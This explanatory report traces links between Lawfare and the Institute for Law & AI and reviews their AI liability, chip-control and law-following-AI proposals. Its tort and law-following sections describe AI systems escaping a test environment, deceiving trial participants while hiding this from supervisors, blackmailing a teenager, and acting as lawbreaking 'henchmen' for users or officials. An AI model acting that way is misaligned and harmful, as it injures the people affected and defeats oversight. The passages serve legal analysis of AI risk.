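# Lawfare and the Institute for Law & AI: how AI safety legal scholarship reaches a national security law publication

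## The two organizations and the people who link them

Lawfare is a nonprofit publication on law and national security. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is a legal research organization that works only on artificial intelligence. Since 2024, LawAI's researchers have written articles for Lawfare and appeared on its podcasts, and a few people have held posts at both organizations. Through them, legal scholarship on AI safety (the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm) reaches national security lawyers and officials. LawAI's people may also influence what Lawfare publishes about AI, but overlapping staff lists show only that they had the opportunity.

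### Lawfare

Benjamin Wittes, Lawfare's editor in chief, started it as a blog with the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Robert Chesney. It launched on September 1, 2010 (Wittes, *The Situation*, 2025). Lawfare describes its subject as "Hard National Security Choices" and aims to be useful to policymakers and practitioners and readable for everyone else. It is free to read. Its in-house editors work with outside contributors, including current and former officials, practicing lawyers, academics and journalists.

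The Lawfare Institute, a tax-exempt charity, publishes Lawfare "in cooperation with" the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Lawfare's executive editor, Natalie Orpett, counted more than 1,000 articles, podcasts, videos, research papers and primary documents in a single year. The website NewsJunkie credits Lawfare with 15 million page views in 2017, when the firing of FBI director James Comey and the Mueller investigation filled the news. That total is weak evidence of who reads Lawfare on AI today.

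AI does not appear among the main subjects that Lawfare lists for itself, though cybersecurity and executive power do, and frontier AI touches both. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the category moves as models improve. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper that appears on the publication list in GovAI's *Cullen O'Keefe*, tied the term to risks to public safety. (GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, and O'Keefe is now LawAI's head of research.)

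In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its AI model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The act is a Korean War-era statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The day after Hegseth's threat, Lawfare published an explanation of the statute by Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who held posts at both Lawfare and LawAI.

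### The Institute for Law & AI

LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* traces the institute to Harvard Law School in 2019, where Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met. With help from O'Keefe and Jonas Freund, they launched the Legal Priorities Project to work out which areas of legal research would matter most. Winter, now an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge, directs the institute.

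Contributors to the *Institute for Law and AI* page on the EA Forum, an online forum for the effective altruism movement, give a slightly different history. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The contributors write that the project began in 2020, from an idea raised two years earlier in an effective altruism group at the law school, and that its purpose is to reduce existential risk and help future generations flourish. LawAI now gives its mission as "security, welfare, and the rule of law," and doesn't mention effective altruism in its own history. The different dates are easy to reconcile, since the project could have started as conversation and launched later. The change in how its purpose is described matters more to a reader who wants to know where LawAI's priorities came from.

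The organization changed its name after narrowing its work. The founders first looked at problems ranging from pandemic preparedness to the design of institutions. They dropped the other topics after becoming convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge of their time and that rigorous legal research on it was scarce. LawAI's history gives no date for the renaming, but EA Forum posts place it between November 28, 2023, when a post about three new reports still linked to the Legal Priorities Project's website, and February 7, 2024, when the organization was advertising "LawAI's Summer Research Fellowship." The institute began appearing on Lawfare at about the same time.

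LawAI has three research teams. US Law and Policy studies what American regulators can already do, how to regulate AI through computing power, and how liability and insurance for AI would work. EU Law mainly studies the European Union's rules for general-purpose models. Legal Frontiers develops newer ideas, such as law-following AI, in which AI agents are designed to refuse illegal actions.

According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*, its staff grew from 20 to 28 during the year, and its expenses were $5.1 million, about 71% of it for staff. The institute received 6,089 applications for its seasonal research fellowships, up from 638 the year before, and planned to expand its staff by half in 2026. Its lawyers also draft model legislation and review bills for state and federal legislatures, and in 2025 they briefed congressional staff on a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. A LawAI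 author who analyzes a bill on Lawfare may therefore belong to an organization that has advised legislators on the same subject.

### Alan Rozenshtein

Rozenshtein's connection with Lawfare is older than LawAI. He contributed to the site as a student at Harvard Law School, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's page *Alan Rozenshtein*. From October 2014 to April 2017 he worked on cybersecurity and foreign intelligence in the Justice Department's National Security Division. He then went to Minnesota, where he earned tenure in 2024. He also became Lawfare's research director and a senior editor, a visiting senior fellow at LawAI, and a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings, Lawfare's partner think tank.

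Rozenshtein has since joined Anthropic. On May 1, 2026, Lawfare still listed him as its research director in the author notes to O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*. A stored copy of his Lawfare author page, *Alan Z. Rozenshtein*, shows that by June 6 he was a member of technical staff at Anthropic, on leave from Minnesota. By late August, his LawAI profile, *Prof Alan Z. Rozenshtein*, listed him as a senior research affiliate of the institute and a contributing editor at Lawfare, alongside his Anthropic job. Neither profile gives the date he started at Anthropic.

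Rozenshtein (2026) published *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* on February 25, more than two months before the earliest of those dates. He argued that what the act allowed depended on what the Pentagon was demanding. Nobody disputed that the act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders. It also lets the president compel companies to accept contracts, and it lets him allocate goods and services on conditions he chooses. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and its limits remain largely untested.

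If the Pentagon demanded the existing Claude without Anthropic's contractual restrictions, the government could argue that it was asking for the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could argue that it doesn't sell such a product to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the statute's broad wording arguably favored the government. A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards looked much more like a demand for a new product, which the statute does not clearly authorize, and it would also raise free speech questions. He concluded that Congress should set the rules for military AI.

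He leaned toward the government on the demand he considered most likely, which would be odd if he were arguing on behalf of a future employer. The dates don't show that he had any tie to Anthropic to disclose in February, but they also don't show when he and the company began talking.

Lawfare's author note did not mention Rozenshtein's post at LawAI, which he held at the time. The note listed his posts at Minnesota, Lawfare and Brookings, his membership of the Council on Foreign Relations and his Justice Department career, and added that he "speaks and consults on technology policy matters." In the article he twice drew on the analysis of Charlie Bullock without mentioning that Bullock is a senior research fellow at LawAI. Lawfare's readers could not tell from the page that Rozenshtein and an expert he cited belonged to the same institute. LawAI then republished the piece on its own site.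 The omission is small, since both affiliations were public elsewhere and LawAI had no evident stake in the contract dispute. But it recurred on May 1, in the article on AI in the executive branch by O'Keefe, Winter and Rozenshtein. All three held LawAI posts, but Lawfare identified Rozenshtein only with other institutions, so the article looked like a collaboration between LawAI and Lawfare's research director.

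### Kevin Frazier and the Tarbell fellowship

Kevin Frazier clerked for the chief justice of Montana, then taught law at St. Thomas University and did research with LawAI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kevin Frazier* (2025). In 2024 he was also a Tarbell fellow at Lawfare, and Rozenshtein interviewed him on Lawfare's podcast about a paper he had written for Lawfare. By May 2025 he had a fellowship in AI innovation and law at the University of Texas School of Law and was a contributing editor at Lawfare, where he was a senior editor by July. LawAI still counted him among its research affiliates for 2025.

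That affiliation does not imply a regulatory agenda. In "Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulations," Frazier argued that AI regulation was under-theorized and under-enforced, and that governments needed better evidence about specific risks, much as research on car accidents had informed road safety. He has also been a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute.

The Tarbell fellowship places journalists in newsrooms to cover AI. In its call for the 2025 class, Tarbell offered nine-month placements with stipends of up to $50,000 and listed Lawfare as a host, along with TIME, The Verge, MIT Technology Review and others. The organizers wanted applicants "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence." They presented journalism as a neglected career for people trying to reduce those risks, partly because journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy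 proposals & safety standards." Terms may have differed for Frazier's earlier class. Lawfare later had another Tarbell fellow, Jakub Kraus.

At least one outside program other than LawAI, with an openly stated concern about AI risk, has helped to staff Lawfare's AI coverage. Any test of LawAI's influence has to allow for that, because if Lawfare now publishes more on AI safety, a subsidized reporter may explain some of the increase. Frazier's case also shows that fellows do not always reach the conclusions the organizers hope for.

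### Cullen O'Keefe

O'Keefe is an outside contributor to Lawfare with no editorial post there, and Lawfare's *Cullen O'Keefe* identifies him with LawAI. He graduated from Harvard Law School in 2019, helped start the Legal Priorities Project, and served as a founding advisor and board member. He spent four and a half years in policy and legal jobs at OpenAI before joining LawAI's staff. LawAI's *Cullen O'Keefe* lists him as managing director of research, and he also leads the Legal Frontiers team.

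He moved from an AI company to LawAI, while Rozenshtein moved from LawAI's circle to an AI company. Other LawAI people write for Lawfare without holding a position there, including Bullock and Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants heavier liability for AI developers.

### Articles, reprints and podcasts

Most of the writing that the two organizations share appears first in Lawfare. A LawAI author publishes an article there, and LawAI reprints it with a line crediting the original. LawAI labeled Rozenshtein's Defense Production Act article "Commentary." It gave the same label to O'Keefe (2026), *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, which argues that the riskiest government uses of AI should require congressional approval. But it labeled Rozenshtein (2025), *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the text of a lecture on AI and presidential power, a "Blog Post."

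LawAI also counts such pieces as its own output. Its featured publications for 2025 include that lecture, an article by Bullock on how federal law should displace state AI laws, and one on trade secrets by Julius Hattingh, a former summer fellow. LawAI therefore uses Lawfare much as it would a law review, though Lawfare publishes faster and has more readers in government. The reprints are evidence that LawAI values Lawfare, but they don't explain why Lawfare's editors accepted the articles.

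Interviews bring LawAI's longer papers to people who don't read law reviews. On May 14, 2025, Frazier and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University interviewed O'Keefe, LawAI's research director, about a LawAI paper on law-following AI for *Lawfare Daily*, the publication's general podcast (Frazier, DiResta and colleagues, 2025). The episode description identified Frazier by his posts at Texas and *Lawfare*; he was also a LawAI affiliate. DiResta does not appear on LawAI's list of staff and affiliates.

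In July 2025 Lawfare and the University of Texas School of Law launched *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI, law and policy hosted by Rozenshtein and Frazier. Most episodes are conversations with one or two guests. The hosts also make quick-response episodes after major announcements. One of the first brought together four think tank analysts within hours of the release of the federal government's AI Action Plan. Other episodes are recorded live at law schools.

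Both original hosts therefore had LawAI affiliations, and people from LawAI also appear as guests. Lawfare's episode list, *Latest in Scaling Laws*, includes Winter and Bullock on "radical optionality," LawAI's term for policies that keep a government's choices open while the course of AI remains uncertain. The list also includes a Google DeepMind policy specialist, two economists and the founder of a technology company. While he was still Lawfare's research director, Rozenshtein also joined Frazier for a Lawfare interview with Amanda Askell, the main author of Anthropic's document setting out Claude's values. This suggests that both LawAI and the AI companies had easy access to the program.

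### Money

LawAI spent $5.1 million in 2025, more than twice the $2.1 million that Lawfare spent in 2024, on revenue of $1.9 million, according to Lucidodata, a company that republishes nonprofits' tax data.

Lawfare's institutional funders are fairly easy to trace. Grantable's *Lawfare Institute*, a tally drawn from tax filings, shows $4.6 million from 18 grantmakers between 2018 and 2024:

| Funder | Total | Years |
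|---|---|---|
| William & Flora Hewlett Foundation | $2,120,000 | 2020–2023 |
| John S. and James L. Knight Foundation | $745,000 | 2022–2024 |
| Pritzker Military Foundation | $505,100 | 2020–2023 |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $400,000 | 2020–2021 |
| Klarman Family Foundation | $300,000 | 2021–2023 |

Brookings gave $50,000 in 2023 for "research collaboration." None of the thirty most recent grants has AI as its stated purpose. The closest are two Knight grants of $60,000 each for white papers on law, government and technology. The tally stops at 2024, before Scaling Laws began, and excludes the small donations and corporate sponsorships that Lawfare also invites.

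LawAI discloses less about its funding. In the finances section of its 2025 report, it thanks foundations and individual donors but names none. The EA Forum page cites a 2021 grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the posts under the same heading include the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 grant recommendations. These references suggest that the two funds, which both support work on existential risk, may have funded LawAI in its early years. The page gives no amounts, and grants from 2021 would not show who funds LawAI now. Tarbell told applicants what the stipend was and which newsrooms took part, but not where the money came from.

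Lawfare and LawAI have no recorded funder in common, but this is weak evidence that none exists. One of the two donor lists is missing, and the other doesn't name the individual donors whose money is passed on by the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

There is also no record of a formal partnership, and neither organization describes the other as a partner. This absence is stronger evidence because both organizations credit partners elsewhere. Lawfare does so prominently, naming Brookings on its masthead, the University of Texas in the introduction to Scaling Laws, and the production company Goat Rodeo on several podcasts. LawAI credits the University of Cambridge for their joint commentary on European AI law.

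## Should liability or regulation lead? The 2024 exchange on Lawfare

In 2024 Lawfare published two articles that disagreed about how the law should control the risks of frontier AI. In May, in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung (2024) argued that regulation should be the main way to control these risks and that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulation is in place. In August, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Gabriel Weil (2024) replied that liability should come first, because it makes developers bear the risks they impose on other people.

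Van der Merwe and Anderljung worked with GovAI, Ramakrishnan teaches at Yale Law School, and Weil teaches at Touro University. Harvard College (2026) listed Weil as a non-resident senior fellow at LawAI in the notice for a February 2026 talk, but gave no start date. LawAI was already promoting his work in 2024, when it reprinted his Lawfare article and published a blog post of his in the same month, but it is uncertain whether he held a post there yet.

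### Negligence, strict liability and punitive damages

Tort law covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts, from car accidents to medical malpractice. Each American state has its own version, which judges have mostly built case by case and legislatures can change.

Negligence is the default rule. Everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably endanger, and a plaintiff must show that the defendant failed to take that care and thereby caused an injury. Courts treat a breach of a safety statute, or of the industry's usual precautions, as strong evidence of negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues pointed out that AI developers already face this liability. In one of their hypothetical cases, a model writes a computer worm during testing, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026)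 cites a similar incident that has since happened, in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays even after taking every reasonable precaution. Courts apply it to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, the examples Weil gives in *Your AI Breaks It?* Judges look at how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and how common it is. Only a few companies build frontier AI, which helps the argument for including it, but courts rarely add to the list. (Products liability, which mixes fault with strict liability, may also apply if courts decide that an AI model is a product.)

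Compensatory damages repay victims for what they lost. Punitive damages are an additional award that, under current law, a plaintiff can usually get only by proving malice or recklessness.

### The case for regulation

A lawsuit needs an injured person who can trace the injury to a defendant. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which company's model. Other harms, such as damage to elections, may leave nobody with a claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues also thought courts would move too slowly. Tort cases can take years or decades, and most viable ones settle before a judge makes new law.

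How well liability deters a company also depends on how dangerous the company thinks its model is. If several companies consider releasing a risky model, the one that most underestimates the risk may be the first to go ahead. A regulator can require the same precautions of all of them. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages stops growing once the harm is large enough to bankrupt it.

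The three authors still saw advantages in tort. Courts can judge precautions as the technology changes, while a regulator has to keep rewriting its rules. Lobbyists may find it harder to influence courts across fifty states than one agency. Liability also gives companies a reason to do more than the rules require, so the authors warned against broad immunity for AI companies. They did not know when Congress would create an adequate regulatory regime, which was partly why they wanted legislatures to strengthen tort law in the meantime. But if they had to choose between liability and regulation, they would "probably" choose regulation.

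### How Weil's proposal works

Weil starts from what economists call a negative externality. AI companies and their customers get most of the benefit of a powerful model, while strangers bear much of the risk. The usual remedy is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it. A tax works well for climate change because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. With AI, a tax is hard to set because two models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, but victims will often be able to identify the system that hurt them.

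He also doubts that regulators would know what to require, because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. Negligence liability has a similar weakness, since it requires only established precautions. Strict liability gives companies a reason to look for better precautions, or to wait until they exist.

Compensatory damages can't do this for the worst catastrophes. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid the damages. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposed using punitive damages to "pull forward" the liability. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more, the court would make the developer pay for the larger risk as well.

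In an example from his Lawfare article, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected value of that harm is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages.

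The calculation gets harder when most dangerous systems never have a small accident. Suppose a system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $1 billion. Suppose also that only 1 such risk in 20 leads to a case in which a court can award damages. If the court awards $1 billion in each of those cases, developers pay an average of only $50 million for every $1 billion of risk they create. To make developers pay in full, courts would have to award $20 billion in each case.

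Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives this formula for one plaintiff's share:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the plaintiff's punitive damages.
- N is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct.
- EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If halving the expected injury would halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1; if it would cut that risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
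- EA is the average of the same measure across all compensable injuries.

The formula gives $20 billion or $1 billion, depending on what CT means. If CT is the harm the developer should have expected in advance, an accident with a 1 in 20 chance counts at a twentieth of its harm. CP/CT is then 20 and, with EP equal to EA, the award is $20 billion. But Weil also treats CT as the compensable harm the system actually did. That makes CP/CT equal to 1 for a single accident with a single victim, and the award is $1 billion. His clinical trial follows the second reading, because the participants together receive exactly $2 billion, with nothing added for risky systems that never reach court. Weil says he wants developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. Without the multiplier, the scheme achieves this only if a compensable accident is certain.

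Weil also proposes mandatory insurance to address companies whose leaders don't believe in the danger. The required coverage would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A company could deploy the model only if it persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy or investors to put up enough capital for it to insure itself. The insurer would bring more cautious judgment to the decision, and the company would start paying for the risk on the day of release.

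Weil admits that this is partly regulation. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk* (2024), he suggested that a regulator could decide how much coverage each system needs by estimating the worst harm it could do. The regulator would have to make that estimate before release, when, by his own account, officials know least.

The insurance market is also much smaller than the proposal needs. Weil told Filan that policies tend to max out at around $10 billion, whereas his paper had assumed that companies could insure against harms of up to $1 trillion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so $10 billion covers about a thousand deaths. The $20 billion award in the illustration is twice as large as the biggest policies. Weil proposed starting with a low threshold and raising it for companies that prove they can buy more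 coverage.

### Objections and replies

A developer might eliminate the small accidents and leave the larger danger in place. Weil's formula partly guards against this. The ratio EP/EA directs more of the punitive damages to injuries whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely, and reducing the number of other accidents does not lower the total. But a developer that eliminates all compensable accidents pays no punitive damages, however much catastrophic risk remains. Weil concedes that if developers and their insurers are confident there will be no such "warning shots," they may rationally take too much risk. He sees no strong reason to expect this, but he doesn't estimate how often warning shots would occur, and the whole scheme depends on that number. The OpenAI escape shows that a frontier system can fail visibly without causing a catastrophe, but it is little evidence of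 whether the most dangerous systems would do so.

Courts might also reject this use of punitive damages. The punitive award in the clinical trial is 200 times the compensatory award, and judges concerned with due process have been reluctant to approve high multiples. Weil replies that some precedents support them, and that state courts can drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. He would rather have legislatures drop it, since developers would then know the rules before anyone got hurt. His reply is good on malice but weaker on the size of awards, because a statute can't override the limits that courts find in the Constitution.

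Strict liability has doctrinal problems of its own. Courts have generally refused to apply the rule for abnormally dangerous activities to people who sell dangerous things, as opposed to those who use them. Ramakrishnan adds that the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, excludes activities in common use, and that dangerous AI capabilities may soon be common. Legislatures could get around both problems, but they would still have to decide which capabilities trigger strict liability. The ability to attack a power grid autonomously probably should, but the answer is much less clear for a model that can only find weaknesses in code.

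The hardest question arises because a company can lose no more than its assets, and Ramakrishnan uses this limit to argue for negligence over strict liability. In one of his examples, a company worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion of damage and can choose among three levels of precaution or take none. For each choice, the table adds the cost of precaution to the company's expected loss under strict liability, which cannot exceed its $5 billion in assets.

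| Precautions | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Company's total expected cost | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the company takes only the basic precautions, even though the comprehensive ones would prevent a further $1.8 billion of expected harm for an extra $190 million. Under negligence, it can avoid liability by taking precautions that courts consider reasonable. If courts accept the advanced precautions, the company will take them, because they cost $50 million with no liability, compared with $60 million for the basic precautions with liability. But if courts require the comprehensive precautions, it is still cheaper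 for the company to take the basic ones and risk bankruptcy. So on Ramakrishnan's figures, negligence does better than strict liability only if courts require less care than would be best for society.

The table leaves out Weil's punitive damages, which he designed for this gap. With basic precautions, the expected harm beyond the company's assets is about $1.95 billion. If an accident were certain to happen and reach court, the company could pay that amount in punitive damages, and comprehensive precautions would become its cheapest choice. But if warning shots were rare and only 1 risk in 20 led to a case, the awards would have to be about $39 billion each. That is nearly eight times what the company owns, so it could not pay them in full.

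Liability also does little to pay for safety research that everyone can use. A company that discovers a better way to make AI safe can't easily keep the idea to itself, so it captures only part of the value and invests too little. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes this and suggests prizes and public subsidies. He also accepts that developers may move to countries with weaker rules, that governments can shield themselves from lawsuits, and that some chains of cause and effect are too long for a court to assign liability. For example, if a company publishes details that help its rivals catch up, and the leading company then cuts corners to stay ahead, nobody can sensibly sue the company that published the details for what follows. In his Lawfare article, he allowed that this might justify directly regulating the open release of models.

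### The argument after 2024

Weil defended liability again the following year against Kevin Frazier, who was then also affiliated with LawAI. The exchange took place in *AI Frontiers*, not on Lawfare. According to Weil's summary in *The case for AI liability* (2025), Frazier supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation. He feared that differing state liability rules would hold back innovation and hurt smaller developers, and he thought judges and state governments lacked the expertise to apply them consistently.

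Weil answered that disagreement about AI risk is a reason to prefer liability. Regulators need some agreement about the danger before they can write rules, whereas a court can wait for an actual injury. He also argued that strict liability avoids a patchwork of state rules, since it gives companies no list of requirements that could differ between states. This argument is only partly convincing, because states could still disagree about when strict liability applies and how much a defendant owes. Van der Merwe and colleagues had already noted how differently states treat gun manufacturers after mass shootings.

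By then he had helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. Under existing law, the victims would have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. To hold the developer liable under the bill, they would instead have to show that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The bill is much narrower than the 2024 proposal and does not require anyone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

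Weil has since retitled his original paper *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, and it is due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027. In a July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, he argued that negligence fails when no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replied that releasing the model can itself be negligent. Courts have said, for example, that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. The two disagree partly about what courts will do. Weil compares AI to driving, where a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be less lenient with AI companies, because society has not accepted the risks of releasing a dangerous model as it has the ordinary risks of driving.

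Ramakrishnan's other main argument is that AI developers don't capture all the good their models do, so making them pay for all the harm could lead them to withhold useful abilities, such as help with medical diagnosis. Weil had proposed subsidies for those benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that even a heavily subsidized company would have its model refuse a request for code if one user in many might misuse it and leave the company liable. Only a subsidy for that particular kind of help would change the decision, and he doubts that any legislature could design one.

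Ramakrishnan does not think negligence is enough either. The threat of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating and disclosing dangers, and frontier AI companies know more about those dangers than anyone else. He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that cause harm after failing to look for risks or to employ independent auditors. Like Weil, he would use damages beyond compensation to change behavior, but he would base them on conduct that a court can examine, whereas Weil's approach requires a jury to quantify a catastrophe that never happened. Even so, Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require companies to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs, under independent supervision.

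His position has changed more than Weil's. In September 2024, four months after the Lawfare article, he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature, since highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In 2026 he quoted that passage and added that these capabilities were now emerging.

The scholars on both sides belonged to the same professional circle. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article thanks both Weil and LawAI's Cullen O'Keefe for suggestions and conversations, and Ramakrishnan had by then written with O'Keefe and other LawAI staff about law-following AI. The two sides had a real disagreement about liability in Lawfare, but they already agreed that frontier AI might cause a catastrophe and that the law should do something about it.

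## Proposals to bind AI agents, governments and chip supply by law

Weil conceded that developers can escape liability by moving to countries with weaker rules, and that governments can shield themselves from lawsuits. LawAI's Cullen O'Keefe published proposals in Lawfare to address both problems. In 2024 he suggested that the United States and its allies use their control of advanced chips to spread safety rules abroad. In 2025 he and his co-authors argued that AI agents working for the government should have to refuse illegal orders.

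### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a bargain for AI similar to the one President Eisenhower outlined for nuclear technology. Lawfare published the article on July 10, 2024, and LawAI reprinted it with credit to Lawfare. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, Eisenhower described how the United States hoped to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. The speech laid the groundwork for today's nuclear rules and institutions.

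Each member country would regulate its own frontier AI under common standards that cover only global catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics or AI agents that nobody can control. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, and models without any would be exempt from the agreement. The countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits, for example through subsidized access, local computing capacity or cash. Members would also work together to prevent other countries from obtaining high-risk models.

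These commitments support one another. Sharing the benefits compensates countries for the cost of regulation, and chip controls stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. A country that broke the rules could lose access to chips and frontier models.

O'Keefe focused on chips because people can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, while very few companies can make advanced chips. In 2024 the Dutch company ASML made all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce these chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, made 90 percent of the chips. The United States and its democratic allies accounted for more than 90 percent of the supply chain's value. O'Keefe thought the agreement might start as a club for coordinating export controls, like the one Western countries ran during the Cold War. A central body would write the standards, national governments would enforce them, and inspectors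 and other members would check compliance.

He named many of the weaknesses himself. Uranium has few uses, but chips are in phones and game consoles, so controlling them could intrude much further into ordinary life. Nobody knows how to verify what a country does with its chips at an acceptable cost. Governments may also be lenient with their own leading companies or build frontier systems themselves. The allies' lead may not last, since China had already surprised many observers by making fairly advanced chips with older machines.

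Kevin Frazier interviewed O'Keefe about the plan two weeks later on *Lawfare Daily*, after disclosing that he had been a summer fellow at LawAI (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja 2024, *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"*). O'Keefe said he wasn't especially optimistic that American institutions would act, though he hoped that demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would create some urgency. Frazier also asked whether the plan was a new form of colonialism, with rich countries telling everyone else to trust them with AI. O'Keefe took the concern seriously and answered that an AI catastrophe would hurt poor countries too, and that generous sharing would make the restrictions fair.

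But when Frazier asked what sharing would look like, O'Keefe was "really not sure," so his defense of the plan's fairness depends on the plan's least developed part. He recognized in the article that sharing also involves a tradeoff. A country that receives chips and model weights (the files needed to run a model) could leave the agreement and keep them. Offering access to models hosted elsewhere would avoid this but leave poorer countries dependent on the current leaders, which was Frazier's complaint.

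### Why agents should refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) developed the argument for law-following AI over more than 70 pages in *Law-Following AI*, published in the *Fordham Law Review*. Lawfare published a shorter version, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, on May 14, 2025, along with O'Keefe's podcast interview.

The argument starts from a future AI agent that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. People use computers to commit fraud, blackmail and illegal surveillance, so such an agent could do these things too. In one hypothetical case, a criminal gang's agent joins an online chat group and finds a 16-year-old who has just made about $100,000 on a cryptocurrency. It makes fake pornography of him and threatens to send it to everyone he knows unless he hands over most of the money.

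O'Keefe credited part of this story to an earlier Lawfare podcast with the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, so LawAI has also drawn ideas from Lawfare. In 2025 the authors wrote mainly about future agents. An OpenAI model has since escaped from a test environment, which makes their first premise easier to accept.

Their second premise is that a loyal agent won't necessarily obey the law. They call an agent an "AI henchman" if it breaks the law whenever this helps its user and the risk is worth taking. Such an agent doesn't fear prison and has no reason to testify against its user for a lighter sentence. It might even hide a crime from its user, so that the user can honestly deny knowing about it. Even people who want a lawful agent may not get one, because developers can't yet guarantee that an agent will behave as they intend.

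The third premise is that punishing people afterward may not be enough. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan accept that police and lawsuits can do a lot to control private users, but legal immunity often protects governments and their officials. The longer paper gives the example of a prison warden who fakes a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden for violating a constitutional right, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same, the prisoner can't sue the agent, because the relevant federal statute applies only to a "person." The medical staff aren't liable, since the agent deceived them, and in some states the government is immune.

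The example may exaggerate the gap, because a court might blame the officials who put the agent in charge. Congress could also change the statute. But neither would restore the prisoner's sight, which is the better argument for preventing the harm.

The authors conclude that developers should build agents to refuse illegal actions, and that in some settings the law should require it. They point out that the law already treats human agents this way. Employees have no duty to follow unlawful instructions, and soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders. On Lawfare, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan took a firm position only on agents that exercise the government's most coercive domestic powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment. Congress could fund these agents only if the government first shows, by a specified test, that they follow the law.

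### An unlawful search

Suppose an official tells an AI investigator to hack into a journalist's phone and find her sources. The official has no warrant, and there is no emergency that might excuse the lack of one. The search would clearly violate the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches.

A human investigator might refuse on principle or for fear of prosecution. An AI henchman would consider only the risk to the official, and would go ahead if it could hide the evidence. A law-following agent would refuse, though it could help the official apply for a warrant.

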